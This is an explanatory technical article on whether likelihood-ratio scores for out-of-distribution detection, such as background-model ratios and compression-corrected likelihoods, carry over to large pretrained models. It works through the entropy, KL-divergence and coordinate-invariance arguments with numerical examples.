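# Does the likelihood-ratio method for out-of-distribution detection carry over to large pretrained models and modern density estimators?

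## What is the likelihood ratio for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and what problem did it solve?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as a machine-learning model's training data (in-distribution) or a different one (OOD). A classifier trained to distinguish ten kinds of bacteria by fragments of their DNA will assign any fragment to one of the ten, even if it comes from a bacterium that was undiscovered when the training data were collected. An OOD detector gives each input a score, and the system withholds the classifier's answer when the score passes a threshold. The likelihood ratio is one such score, which compares the input's probability under two trained models. Researchers proposed it in 2019, after the more obvious score, the input's probability under a single model, had failed in a way few people expected.

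Much the same problem goes by other names. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues found closely related methods in fields that had developed separately (*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021). The fields differ mostly in how they set up the problem. Novelty detection treats the whole training set as one normal class, anomaly detection allows for some abnormal examples hidden in the training data, and OOD detection usually starts from several known classes.

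A classifier's own confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites an example from earlier work in which rotating a handwritten digit can be enough to make a network classify it as a different digit with high confidence. Such failures led to interest in using a separate model of the inputs alone.

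### Likelihood as a measure of familiarity

A generative model learns the distribution of its inputs, whereas a classifier learns to predict their labels. The model assigns each input $x$ a likelihood $p(x)$, which is the probability of $x$ under the model, or the probability density if the data are continuous. Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the average log-likelihood of the training examples.

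Some kinds of generative model compute $p(x)$ exactly. An autoregressive model predicts the values in an input one after another, each from those before it, and adds up the logarithms:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \log p(x_d \mid x_{<d})$$

PixelCNN and its successor PixelCNN++ do this for the pixel values of an image. A normalizing flow, such as Glow, uses an invertible network $f$ to map the input $x$ to a point $z$ in a space with a simple density, usually a Gaussian. The log-likelihood of $x$ is $\log p_z(f(x))$ plus a volume term, which accounts for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes space around $x$. Variational autoencoders (VAEs), which pass the input through a compressed hidden code, give only a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

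Image researchers usually report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the input. A lower number means a higher likelihood. The number corresponds roughly to compressed file size. An uncompressed image with 8-bit colour needs 8 bits per value, while a compressor built on a model that reaches 3.5 bits per dimension could in principle use about 3.5.

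Using such a number to detect unfamiliar inputs is an old idea. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) addressed the difficulty of showing that a trained neural network would stay reliable in routine industrial use. It described a quantitative measure of how novel an input is, related that measure to the reliability of the network's output, and demonstrated it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Later work took from it a simple method, which is to fit a density model to the training inputs and refuse to predict wherever $p(x)$ falls below a threshold.

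The recipe needs no labels and no examples of OOD data. The second property is an advantage over training a classifier to separate normal inputs from abnormal ones. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) points out that such a classifier needs abnormal data at training time, and these data may be rare (medical seizures, for example) or come from an adversary. For a long time the recipe was impractical for images and audio because nobody could fit a good density model to them. By 2018 Glow and PixelCNN++ had largely solved that problem, and researchers could test the recipe properly.

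Such tests mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution input. Suppose a detector gives three in-distribution images the scores 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD images the scores 3 and 5. The OOD image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs (all except 3 against 4), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the detector puts almost every pair in the wrong order.

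### The failure of 2018

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and computed likelihoods for SVHN, a set of house-number images of the same size. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, which means the model assigned far higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to new images from its own training distribution. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of roughly $2^{3300}$ in density. The same thing happened with clothing images from Fashion-MNIST as training data and handwritten digits from MNIST as OOD data (2.958 bits per dimension for Fashion-MNIST and 1.833 for MNIST).

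The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods lay to the right of CIFAR-10's, so a few odd images could not account for this. PixelCNN and a VAE behaved in the same way. So did Glow models trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet photographs, though for ImageNet the gap was drastic with SVHN and modest with CIFAR-10. Stopping the training early would not have helped, since the two likelihood curves never crossed during training, and averaging five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. A Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. Of the inputs tested, images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

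What causes it? In Glow the latent term behaved more or less as one would hope, slightly lower for SVHN, and the volume term pushed the total the wrong way. But a version of Glow with the same volume term for every input still preferred SVHN, so the volume term cannot be the whole story. For that restricted version Nalisnick and colleagues had an argument from a second-order expansion. If two data sets share the mean $x_0$, the difference between their average log-likelihoods is approximately

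$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_{\text{OOD}} - \Sigma_{\text{in}})\right\}$$

where the two $\Sigma$ are the covariance matrices. The log-density of the restricted model curves downwards, so the expression is positive whenever the OOD data vary less than the training data. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance in all three colour channels; in the authors' phrase, it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The argument also predicts that greying an image, which shrinks its variance, should raise its likelihood, and it did. The authors called the expansion crude, and it does not cover ordinary Glow, whose volume term varies. It does make the failure look less like a training fault that a better optimiser would cure.

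Choi and colleagues independently reported the same CIFAR-10 result and raised a more general worry that high density doesn't prove an input is typical, even when the model is perfect. In a standard Gaussian with 784 dimensions, for example, density is highest at the centre, but nearly all of the probability lies in a thin shell at a distance of about 28 from it, so a sample at the centre would be extremely unusual.

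Their own remedy was to train an ensemble of models and score each input by the mean of its log-likelihoods minus their variance. This worked very well in their experiments, better than their toy analysis predicted. But it proved fragile when Ren and colleagues, whose method comes next, applied the same score to five models of their own and got an AUROC of 0.146 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

### Dividing by a background model

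Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the problem in DNA sequences. They built a data set that splits bacteria by date of discovery. The in-distribution data are ten classes known before 2011, and the OOD test data are sixty classes first discovered after 2016. Another sixty classes, discovered in the years between, were used for tuning. Each input is a DNA fragment of 250 letters (A, C, G or T). The team trained an LSTM, a recurrent neural network, to predict each letter from the ones before it, and used its log-likelihood as the score. The AUROC was 0.626, not much better than guessing.

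The problem came from GC-content, the share of a fragment's letters that are G or C. It ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and the likelihood of a fragment depended heavily on it. An unfamiliar fragment could get a high likelihood because its letter frequencies suited the model, even if it contained no pattern specific to the training classes. A similar problem occurred with images. For a PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST, the likelihood of an image correlated at 0.85 with the proportion of its pixels that are zero, which measures the amount of black background. MNIST digits have a lot of black background, so they can get a high likelihood too.

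The correction starts from an assumption about how inputs are made. Each position in the input belongs either to a background part $x_B$, governed by statistics of the general population, or to a semantic part $x_S$, which holds the patterns specific to the in-distribution data. In an image these would be the backdrop and the object; in a genome, filler sequence and the short recurring patterns that biologists call motifs. If the parts are independent, the likelihood factorises:

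$$p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$$

A long, predictable background can dominate this product. Now take a second model $p_{\theta_0}$, the background model, which captures the general statistics and little else, and form the logarithm of the ratio between the original model $p_\theta$ and this one:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_B)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)} + \log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}$$

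A low value marks an input as OOD. If both models describe the background equally well, the background term is close to zero and only the semantic term is left. That term is useful only if the original model is also more sharply peaked than the background model on the semantic part. Neither condition is guaranteed, and treating the two parts as independent is a simplification, since in real images they are certainly dependent to some degree.

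For an autoregressive model, the log of the ratio is a sum over positions of $\log p_\theta(x_d \mid x_{<d}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_d \mid x_{<d})$. This term is close to zero where the two models agree, so nobody has to label positions as background or semantic.

A made-up case shows how this can reverse a ranking. Take two ten-letter sequences, each with eight background letters and a two-letter motif. The original model has learned the familiar sequence's motif and gives every letter in that sequence a probability of 1/2, which is 1 bit per letter and 10 bits in total. In the unfamiliar sequence, the background is more monotonous and takes half a bit per letter, while the unknown motif takes 2 bits per letter, the same as blind guessing among four letters. That total is 8 bits, so plain likelihood ranks the unfamiliar sequence higher. The background model treats background letters the same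 way but has learned no motifs, so it uses 2 bits for every motif letter, giving 12 bits for the familiar sequence and 8 for the unfamiliar one. The log-ratios are then 12 − 10 = 2 and 8 − 8 = 0, and the familiar sequence ranks higher. The real image data showed a similar pattern, with log-ratios clustered around zero for MNIST digits and mostly positive for Fashion-MNIST images.

Ren and colleagues trained the background model on corrupted copies of the training data, using the same architecture as the first model. The corruption imitates genetic mutation by changing each position, independently and with probability $\mu$, to a random letter or pixel value. An eight-letter motif has about a 43% chance of surviving intact at $\mu = 0.1$ and about a 17% chance at 0.2, while the overall letter frequencies shift only a little. Rates between 0.1 and 0.2 worked for most of the experiments. They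 optionally added an $L_2$ penalty on the background model's weights, which also discourages it from memorising specifics.

The choice of background model matters, though, so the mutation rate has to be chosen carefully. On the genomes, with no penalty, a rate of 0.01 left the background model too similar to the original and gave an AUROC of 0.551 on the tuning data, while a rate of 0.2 gave 0.763. For Fashion-MNIST the best rate was 0.3, which is outside the usual range. The team found it using another OOD data set, NotMNIST, which contains images of letters. AUROC on NotMNIST ranged from 0.358 to 0.798 across the settings they tried. They also tuned without real OOD data, using lightly mutated training images as a substitute, and still reached an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST, so the method can work without OOD examples, with some loss in performance.

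| In-distribution / OOD | Plain likelihood | Ratio, mutation only | Ratio, mutation and penalty | Best other detector in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.089 | 0.973 | 0.994 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.946 |
| Bacterial genomes | 0.626 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.697 |

These are AUROC values from Ren and colleagues, averaged over ten training runs. In a single run on Fashion-MNIST, also reported in the paper, the value rose from 0.091 to 0.996. All the image models were PixelCNN++. The other detectors in the last column all used classifiers and so needed labels, unlike the ratio. On CIFAR-10, the strongest of them, an ensemble of twenty classifiers, did slightly better than the ratio.

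On images, the ratio turned an almost fully reversed ranking into an almost correct one. Maps of the per-pixel terms fit the explanation that background pixels dominated the likelihood, while the ratio put more weight on the object's pixels. The improvement on genomes was smaller. At a true positive rate of 80%, the false positive rate fell from 0.661 to 0.474, which is still high for a diagnostic tool. The ratio tended to detect OOD classes better the further they were genetically from the training classes, with a correlation of 0.57. For the two closest classes, *Lelliottia* and *Leclercia*, its AUROC was close to chance, at 0.535 and 0.514, while the classifier ensemble reached 0.866 and 0.807. Inputs like these, which differ from the training data only in class or meaning, are called near-OOD. House numbers compared with photographs of animals are far-OOD because they also differ in domain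 and style, and this method detects them much more easily.

### Subtracting the compressed size

A few months later, a second group reached a similar formula from a different observation. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) used a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 to compute likelihoods for many data sets, then ranked them. Constant-colour images had the highest likelihoods, followed by handwritten characters, digits and clothes on empty black backgrounds. Traffic signs and busy photographs ranked near the bottom, and random noise had the lowest likelihoods. Simpler images had higher likelihoods, whatever they depicted.

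To check this in a controlled test, they simplified images of pure noise in steps, averaging the pixels over square blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and finally 32 pixels a side. Each time, they scaled the result back up to full size. The last step leaves one flat colour. The versions differed only in how much they were simplified, and the likelihood rose as the images became simpler.

Measuring simplicity in general is harder, because no algorithm can compute the theoretical measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the input. A lossless compressor gives an upper bound, so Serrà and colleagues used the compressed size of the image, divided by its number of values, as their complexity estimate $L(x)$. They tried PNG, JPEG2000 and the more modern FLIF as compressors. With every compressor, the correlation between $L(x)$ and the log-likelihood was −0.9 or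 stronger for models trained on CIFAR-10 and −0.75 or stronger for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. Compressed size alone separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN about as badly as the likelihood did (an AUROC of 0.077 against 0.083). On this evidence, a trained Glow's likelihood mostly measures how well the image compresses.

If complexity is the disturbance, one can subtract it. Both quantities are in bits per dimension, so the complexity-corrected score is

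$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

with the log-likelihood taken per dimension, and a higher value means more likely OOD.

$S(x)$ is also a likelihood ratio, expressed as a logarithm. Any lossless compressor implies a probability model, in which an input that compresses to $L$ bits has probability $2^{-L}$. Serrà and colleagues treat the compressor as a universal model, one not specialised in any subject matter. $S(x)$ is then the logarithm of the ratio of the compressor's probability to the trained model's. This is the inverse of Ren and colleagues' ratio, with a ready-made second model in place of a trained one. Both models give a simple unfamiliar image a high probability, and the subtraction removes the advantage that comes from its simplicity. Both give a complex unfamiliar image a low probability, but the compressor's should be higher than that of a model specialised in something else,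 so $S$ is high in this case too. The trained model should give a clearly higher probability than the compressor only for in-distribution inputs. Zero is therefore a natural threshold in principle, though the experiments used $S$ only to rank inputs.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and FLIF as the compressor, the AUROC for SVHN rose from 0.083 to 0.950. With PixelCNN++, it rose from the same value to 0.929, close to what Ren and colleagues had obtained with a trained background model. The AUROC for MNIST digits rose from 0.001 to 1.000, but image sets closer to CIFAR-10 remained much harder to detect. A cruder method, which flags any input with an unusually high or low likelihood, gave 0.845 for SVHN with Glow but only 0.458 for celebrity faces, where $S$ reached 0.863.

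The compression method was more convenient in practice. Ren and colleagues' ratio doubles the computation and requires tuning a mutation rate and a penalty, while $S$ needs only one trained model and an off-the-shelf library. However, the compressor can't be adapted to the data at hand. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) treats both corrections as tests against a stand-in for the unknown OOD distribution, so in its view their success depends on how well the stand-in matches that distribution. More such ratios followed, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) described the existing ones in a common framework and replaced the two generative models with a single binary classifier.

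### What the 2019 experiments left open

Both papers made general claims from a narrow set of experiments. Their models were Glow, PixelCNN++ and an LSTM. The image models were small enough to train on modest hardware, and the images measured at most 32 pixels a side. Serrà and colleagues trained each model for some hours on one consumer graphics card. Ren and colleagues suggested text as a natural case for their split, with common function words as background and content words as the semantic part, but did not test it. Serrà and colleagues expected that suitable compressors would exist for audio and text but did not try any.

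Serrà and colleagues suggested that larger generative models and better compressors should make $S$ more reliable, and they asked for a closer study to confirm it. Their own evidence on model size is weaker than it appears. The paper reports AUROCs of 0.765, 0.783 and 0.950 on SVHN for three Glow models of increasing size, all listed with PNG compression. In its separate comparison of compressors, however, the largest model scores 0.787 with PNG and 0.950 with FLIF, and its figures in the size comparison match the FLIF results on every data set. The columns were probably mixed up. With PNG throughout, the three AUROCs would be 0.765, 0.783 and 0.787, which show little improvement with size.

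## Why should dividing by a second model help, and when must it fail?

Whether the correction should carry over to larger models depends on why it worked on small ones. Statisticians have known since 1933 that a ratio of two likelihoods is the best possible score for telling two distributions apart. But this result requires the second likelihood to come from the true distribution of the OOD data, which nobody knows.

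### The best score if both distributions were known

Let $p$ be the density of in-distribution data and $q$ the density of OOD data, and suppose that someone could compute both exactly. For each input $x$, a detector must decide which distribution produced it. It raises a false alarm whenever it flags an in-distribution input. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, among all rules with the same false alarm rate, the one that catches the most OOD inputs flags every $x$ for which

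$$r(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

exceeds some threshold.

Flagging inputs near $x$ raises the false alarm rate in proportion to $p(x)$ and catches OOD data in proportion to $q(x)$, so a detector catches the most OOD data for a given false alarm rate by flagging inputs where $q(x)/p(x)$ is largest. Suppose inputs come in three kinds, A, B and C, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of in-distribution data and 70%, 10% and 20% of OOD data. Flagging the two kinds least likely in-distribution, B and C, gives a false alarm rate of 50% and catches 30% of OOD inputs. Flagging only A gives the same false alarm rate but catches 70%, even though A is the most common kind in-distribution.

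Since this rule is the best at every false alarm rate, no score can have a higher AUROC than $r$. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* reaches the same score through Bayes' rule. If a fraction $\alpha$ of incoming inputs are OOD, the probability that $x$ is one of them is

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha\, r(x)}}$$

which rises with $r(x)$. The value of $\alpha$ affects where to put the threshold but not how to rank the inputs.

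### Every detector assumes some OOD distribution

In practice $q$ is unknown, so a detector needs a substitute for it. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* calls this substitute an OOD proxy and treats the existing detectors as ratio tests with different proxies. The background model and the compressor of 2019 are two such proxies. Other groups have used a model trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of general images, or a model of the training data that processes only a small patch of the image at a time and so learns texture without layout.

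Plain likelihood fits this scheme too, with a constant as its proxy, because dividing $p(x)$ by a constant doesn't change how it ranks inputs. Thresholding $p(x)$ therefore amounts to assuming that OOD data are spread evenly over the whole input space. For 32-by-32 colour images, such data would be random noise, so plain likelihood is the ideal detector for noise images, and noise did come last in Serrà and colleagues' ranking. House numbers look nothing like noise, so the assumption is wrong for them. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about text, where a uniform proxy amounts to random typing, and uses a pretrained language model as the proxy instead.

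Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a score computed from the likelihood $p(x)$ alone can reach the best AUROC only if $r(x)$ is itself a function of $p(x)$. This means that $q$ must take the same value at any two inputs to which $p$ gives the same density. A uniform $q$ meets this condition, but there is no reason to expect that the distribution of real OOD data does.

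The lemma gives no guarantee for a proxy that differs from $q$, and no proxy works against every OOD distribution. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for essentially any score there are OOD distributions on which it does no better than guessing, even if the score uses the exact in-distribution density. Their construction keeps the distribution of scores the same and rearranges the inputs that share a score. For example, suppose we move each point drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian onto the diagonal line, keeping its distance from the centre. The new data lie on a single line, but their densities under the Gaussian have the same distribution as before, so no threshold on density can separate the two datasets.

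The same construction works against any likelihood ratio. This is a worst-case result, and does not show that a given ratio fails on natural OOD data. But it does mean that one can judge a ratio only against a stated set of OOD data, and that a ratio with a better AUROC on one benchmark may not be the better detector on another.

### Why simple data get high likelihoods

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the failure of plain likelihood with a standard identity from information theory. The entropy $H(q)$ is the average of $-\log_2 q(x)$ over data from $q$. For discrete data it is the smallest average number of bits that a lossless code can use for them. A code designed for another distribution $p$ uses more bits than necessary, and the average excess is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

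$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log_2 \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The average negative log-likelihood of OOD data under $p$ is then

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log_2 p(x)\right] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$$

For in-distribution data the average is just $H(p)$, because a perfect model wastes no bits. Plain likelihood therefore ranks the two data sets in the wrong order, on average, whenever

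$$H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\|p) < H(p)$$

This can happen even if $p$ is exactly right and $q$ is very different from it, as long as the OOD data is simple enough.

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* gives a one-dimensional example, in which $p$ is a standard Gaussian and $q$ is a much narrower one with the same mean. If $q$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, its entropy is 3.32 bits lower than that of $p$, while the KL divergence is only 2.61 bits, so the OOD values have an average negative log-likelihood 0.71 bits lower than the in-distribution values. Over 3,072 independent values, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, the gap would be about 2,200 bits.

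In high dimensions, when OOD inputs have a higher average log-likelihood than in-distribution inputs, they often also have the higher likelihood in most individual comparisons, though this isn't guaranteed. Let $\mu > 0$ be the difference between the two averages, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the difference for a random pair. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show that the OOD input has the higher likelihood in at least a fraction $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$ of pairs. The AUROC of plain likelihood is then at most $\sigma^2/\mu^2$. If $\sigma$ is a third of $\mu$, the AUROC is at most about 0.11.

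This account fits the known reversals, in which the simpler data set always has the higher likelihood. But nobody has confirmed it by measuring the entropy and KL terms. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem inferred that CIFAR-10 has more entropy than SVHN because its images look more complex. They left a direct comparison of the two terms to future work, since entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

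### What the second model cancels

Now add a background model $p_0$ and use the score

$$S(x) = \log_2 p_0(x) - \log_2 p(x)$$

where a higher value means more likely OOD, as with the complexity-corrected score. For OOD data, the entropy appears in both terms and cancels, so the average of $S$ is $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) - \mathrm{KL}(q\|p_0)$. For in-distribution data and a perfect $p$, the average is $-\mathrm{KL}(p\|p_0)$. OOD data therefore score higher on average exactly when

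$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\|p_0) > \mathrm{KL}(q\|p_0)$$

In words, the background model may fit the OOD data worse than it fits the in-distribution data, but only by less than $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$.

Suppose, for illustration, that in bits per dimension $H(p) = 3.0$, $H(q) = 1.5$, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = 0.5$ and $\mathrm{KL}(p\|p_0) = 2.5$. The average negative log-likelihood under $p$ is then $1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0$ bits for OOD data and 3.0 for in-distribution data, so plain likelihood gets the order wrong. Whether the ratio corrects this depends on how well the background model fits the OOD data.

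| Bits per dimension | In-distribution | OOD, with $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p_0) = 2.0$ | OOD, with $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p_0) = 3.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost under $p$ | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cost under $p_0$ | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Score $S$ | −2.5 | −1.5 | −2.7 |

The ranking is right when the divergence is below 3.0 and wrong again when it is above 3.0. For example, OOD data score 1 bit higher than in-distribution data at a divergence of 2.0, but 0.2 bits lower at 3.2.

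Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem conclude that ratio methods intrinsically control for the entropy of the incoming data. That is true of the formula, but the KL terms can reintroduce the entropy. For example, a uniform background model over 8-bit values uses 8 bits per value whatever the input. Its divergence from the in-distribution data is $8 - 3.0 = 5.0$ bits, and from the OOD data $8 - 1.5 = 6.5$ bits. The condition then requires $0.5 + 5.0 > 6.5$, which fails by 1.0 bit, the same shortfall as with plain likelihood. A background model removes the advantage of simple inputs only if it also encodes them in fewer bits, as a compressor is designed to do.

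At the other extreme, a background model identical to $p$ gives every input a score of zero. This is consistent with the poor result Ren and colleagues got on genomes with a very low mutation rate. Near-OOD data are also hard to detect. If the background model fits them about as well as it fits the in-distribution data, the two divergences from $p_0$ cancel, leaving a margin of only $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, which is small when the OOD classes closely resemble the training classes.

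### When the background model has seen the in-distribution data

Large pretrained models make attractive background models because their training data cover so much. But those data may well include the in-distribution data, and it might seem that a model can't serve as a contrast to something it already knows. With exact densities this is not a problem. Suppose a fraction $w$ of the pretraining data comes from $p$ and the rest from $q$:

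$$p_0(x) = w\,p(x) + (1-w)\,q(x)$$

Dividing by $p(x)$ gives

$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p(x)} = w + (1-w)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = w + (1-w)\,r(x)$$

For any $w$ below 1, this rises with $r(x)$. It ranks inputs exactly as the optimal score does, so the AUROC is also optimal.

Real pretraining data contain more than one in-distribution set and one OOD set. If $m$ is the mixture of everything other than $p$, the same algebra applies with $m$ in place of $q$, and the ratio is the best score for separating in-distribution data from the rest of the pretraining data as a whole. The ratio may not be the best score for one particular kind of OOD data within that mixture, but it will still be a good one if $m(x)/p(x)$ is high for those data. The argument doesn't guarantee that the ratio will work for OOD data that the pretraining set doesn't contain.

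The optimal ranking also relies on score differences that may be too small for real models to estimate accurately. Take an OOD input with $r(x) = 2^{20}$, so it is about a million times more probable under $q$ than under $p$, and an in-distribution input with $r(x)$ close to zero. If $w = 0.5$, their scores are about 19 and −1, a gap of 20 bits. If only one pretraining example in a million comes from $q$, the scores are about 1 and 0. The ranking is still correct, but on an image with 3,072 values, an error of 0.001 bits per dimension in either model adds up to about 3 bits, more than the 1-bit gap.

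Dilution alone lowers the score of a strongly OOD input by only about $\log_2 \frac{1}{1-w}$ bits, which is 20 bits when $1-w$ is one in a million. This would hardly affect an image whose log-ratio is thousands of bits, but near-OOD inputs could be missed.

A worse problem is that maximum-likelihood training weights each kind of data by how common it is. If one example in a million comes from $q$, a model that uses 1,000 more bits than necessary on every such example increases its average loss by only 0.001 bits per example. Fitting $q$ would therefore barely reduce the loss, so the learned background model may be close to $p$ with arbitrary errors elsewhere, in which case the ratio mostly measures those errors.

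If the background model is the exact mixture, $p_0(x)$ is never less than $w\,p(x)$, so a perfect in-distribution model can improve on it by at most $\log_2 \frac{1}{w}$ bits on any input. This limit is about 20 bits for a whole document or image if a millionth of the pretraining data is in-distribution. If fine-tuning improves the log-likelihood of new in-distribution data by much more than the limit on average, the pretrained model falls well short of the ideal mixture, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

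### A density depends on the coordinates, a ratio does not

Another argument for the ratio has nothing to do with entropy. The same image can be stored in many ways, for instance with brightness on a linear or a curved scale. Converting between them loses no information, but it does change the density. If $f$ is an invertible map, the density of the converted data is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|}$$

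The determinant plays the same role as the volume term in a normalizing flow, so density falls where the map spreads points out and rises where it pushes them together.

If a brightness value $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $p(x) = 2x$, the bright value 0.9 has nine times the density of the dark value 0.1. Storing the same data as $z = x^4$ reverses this ranking, because the density of $z$ is $2x/(4x^3) = 1/(2x^2)$, which is 50 for the dark value and about 0.6 for the bright one.

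A ratio of two densities avoids this, because changing coordinates divides both by the same determinant. If the background density is $p_0(x) = 1$, it becomes $1/(4x^3)$ in the new coordinates, and the ratio $p/p_0$ is $2x$ in both coordinate systems.

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an input is an anomaly should not depend on how it is stored. They prove that, under mild conditions, one can choose a score for every input in advance and find an invertible map that turns those scores into densities. One such map makes the density the same everywhere, so neither density nor typicality can single out any input. They also prove that one can swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution. Therefore, knowing that the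 data follow a standard Gaussian in some learned space is not enough to identify unusual inputs.

These maps are deliberately adversarial, and nobody stores photographs that way, but image formats do involve arbitrary choices, such as the camera's colour response and the downsampling method. The result also shows that the uniform proxy is ambiguous, since data that are uniform in one set of coordinates are not uniform in another. Järve and colleagues are optimistic about this. They suggest that there may always be a space in which the OOD data are uniform and plain density works, but they leave the proof to future work.

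Coordinate invariance is a modest advantage. It doesn't correct a badly chosen background model, and it holds only if both densities are defined over the same space, so one can't divide a density over pixels by a density over an encoder's features. Discrete data such as text have probabilities rather than densities, and relabelling the data doesn't change those probabilities. Still, Le Lan and Dinh note that choices such as how to split text into tokens are similarly arbitrary.

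### Is the score at fault, or the model?

So far, it is unclear whether a good enough model would avoid the original failure. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argued that the mistake is to look for the region of highest density. Almost all of a distribution's samples come from its typical set, the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to the distribution's entropy. For a high-dimensional Gaussian, this is the thin shell that Choi and colleagues described. SVHN images could likewise have high density under the CIFAR-10 model but lie outside its typical set, which would explain why the model never generates house numbers.

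Their test computes the average negative log-likelihood of a batch of inputs and flags the batch if that average is too far from the training average in either direction. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. But the test depends on out-of-distribution inputs having different likelihoods from the training data. For a PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST, the likelihoods of NotMNIST letters overlapped almost perfectly with those of the clothing images, and the test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches, even with batches of 25 images.

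The entropy identity explains how this can happen. If $H(q) = 2.5$ and $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = 0.5$, OOD data have an average negative log-likelihood of 3.0 bits per dimension, the same as in-distribution data with $H(p) = 3.0$. A typicality test can't distinguish the two because it uses the entropy of the training data but not that of the incoming data, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out. A likelihood ratio with a suitable background model could still distinguish them.

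Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead attribute the high likelihoods of house numbers to estimation error in the model. They argue that even infinitely many samples from the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never include a house number. If so, the two distributions have disjoint supports (no input is possible under both), and a perfect CIFAR-10 model would give every house number a density of zero.

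They also question why the typical set should define what is normal. Consider long strings in which each bit is 1 with probability 75%. The typical set contains strings with about 75% ones. It excludes the all-ones string, although that string is more probable than any string in the set. Replacing one typical string with the all-ones string gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. The choice between the two sets is arbitrary, so being outside the typical set doesn't show that the all-ones string is an anomaly.

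Glow can make such a large error and still generate plausible photographs and do well on held-out data. Suppose the in-distribution data are spread evenly over a million possible inputs, and there are 10,000 possible OOD inputs. A model that moves 1% of its probability from the first group to the second gives each OOD input a probability of $10^{-6}$ and each in-distribution input slightly less. It then ranks every OOD input above every in-distribution one, yet 99% of its samples are still in-distribution and its average log-loss on held-out data rises by only about 0.01, from 13.82 to 13.83. With only 100 possible OOD inputs, giving each the same probability of $10^{-6}$ would raise the loss by about 0.0001, and one sample in 10,000 would be OOD. Smooth images plausibly form a small group of this kind, because far more combinations of pixels make a textured image than a smooth one.

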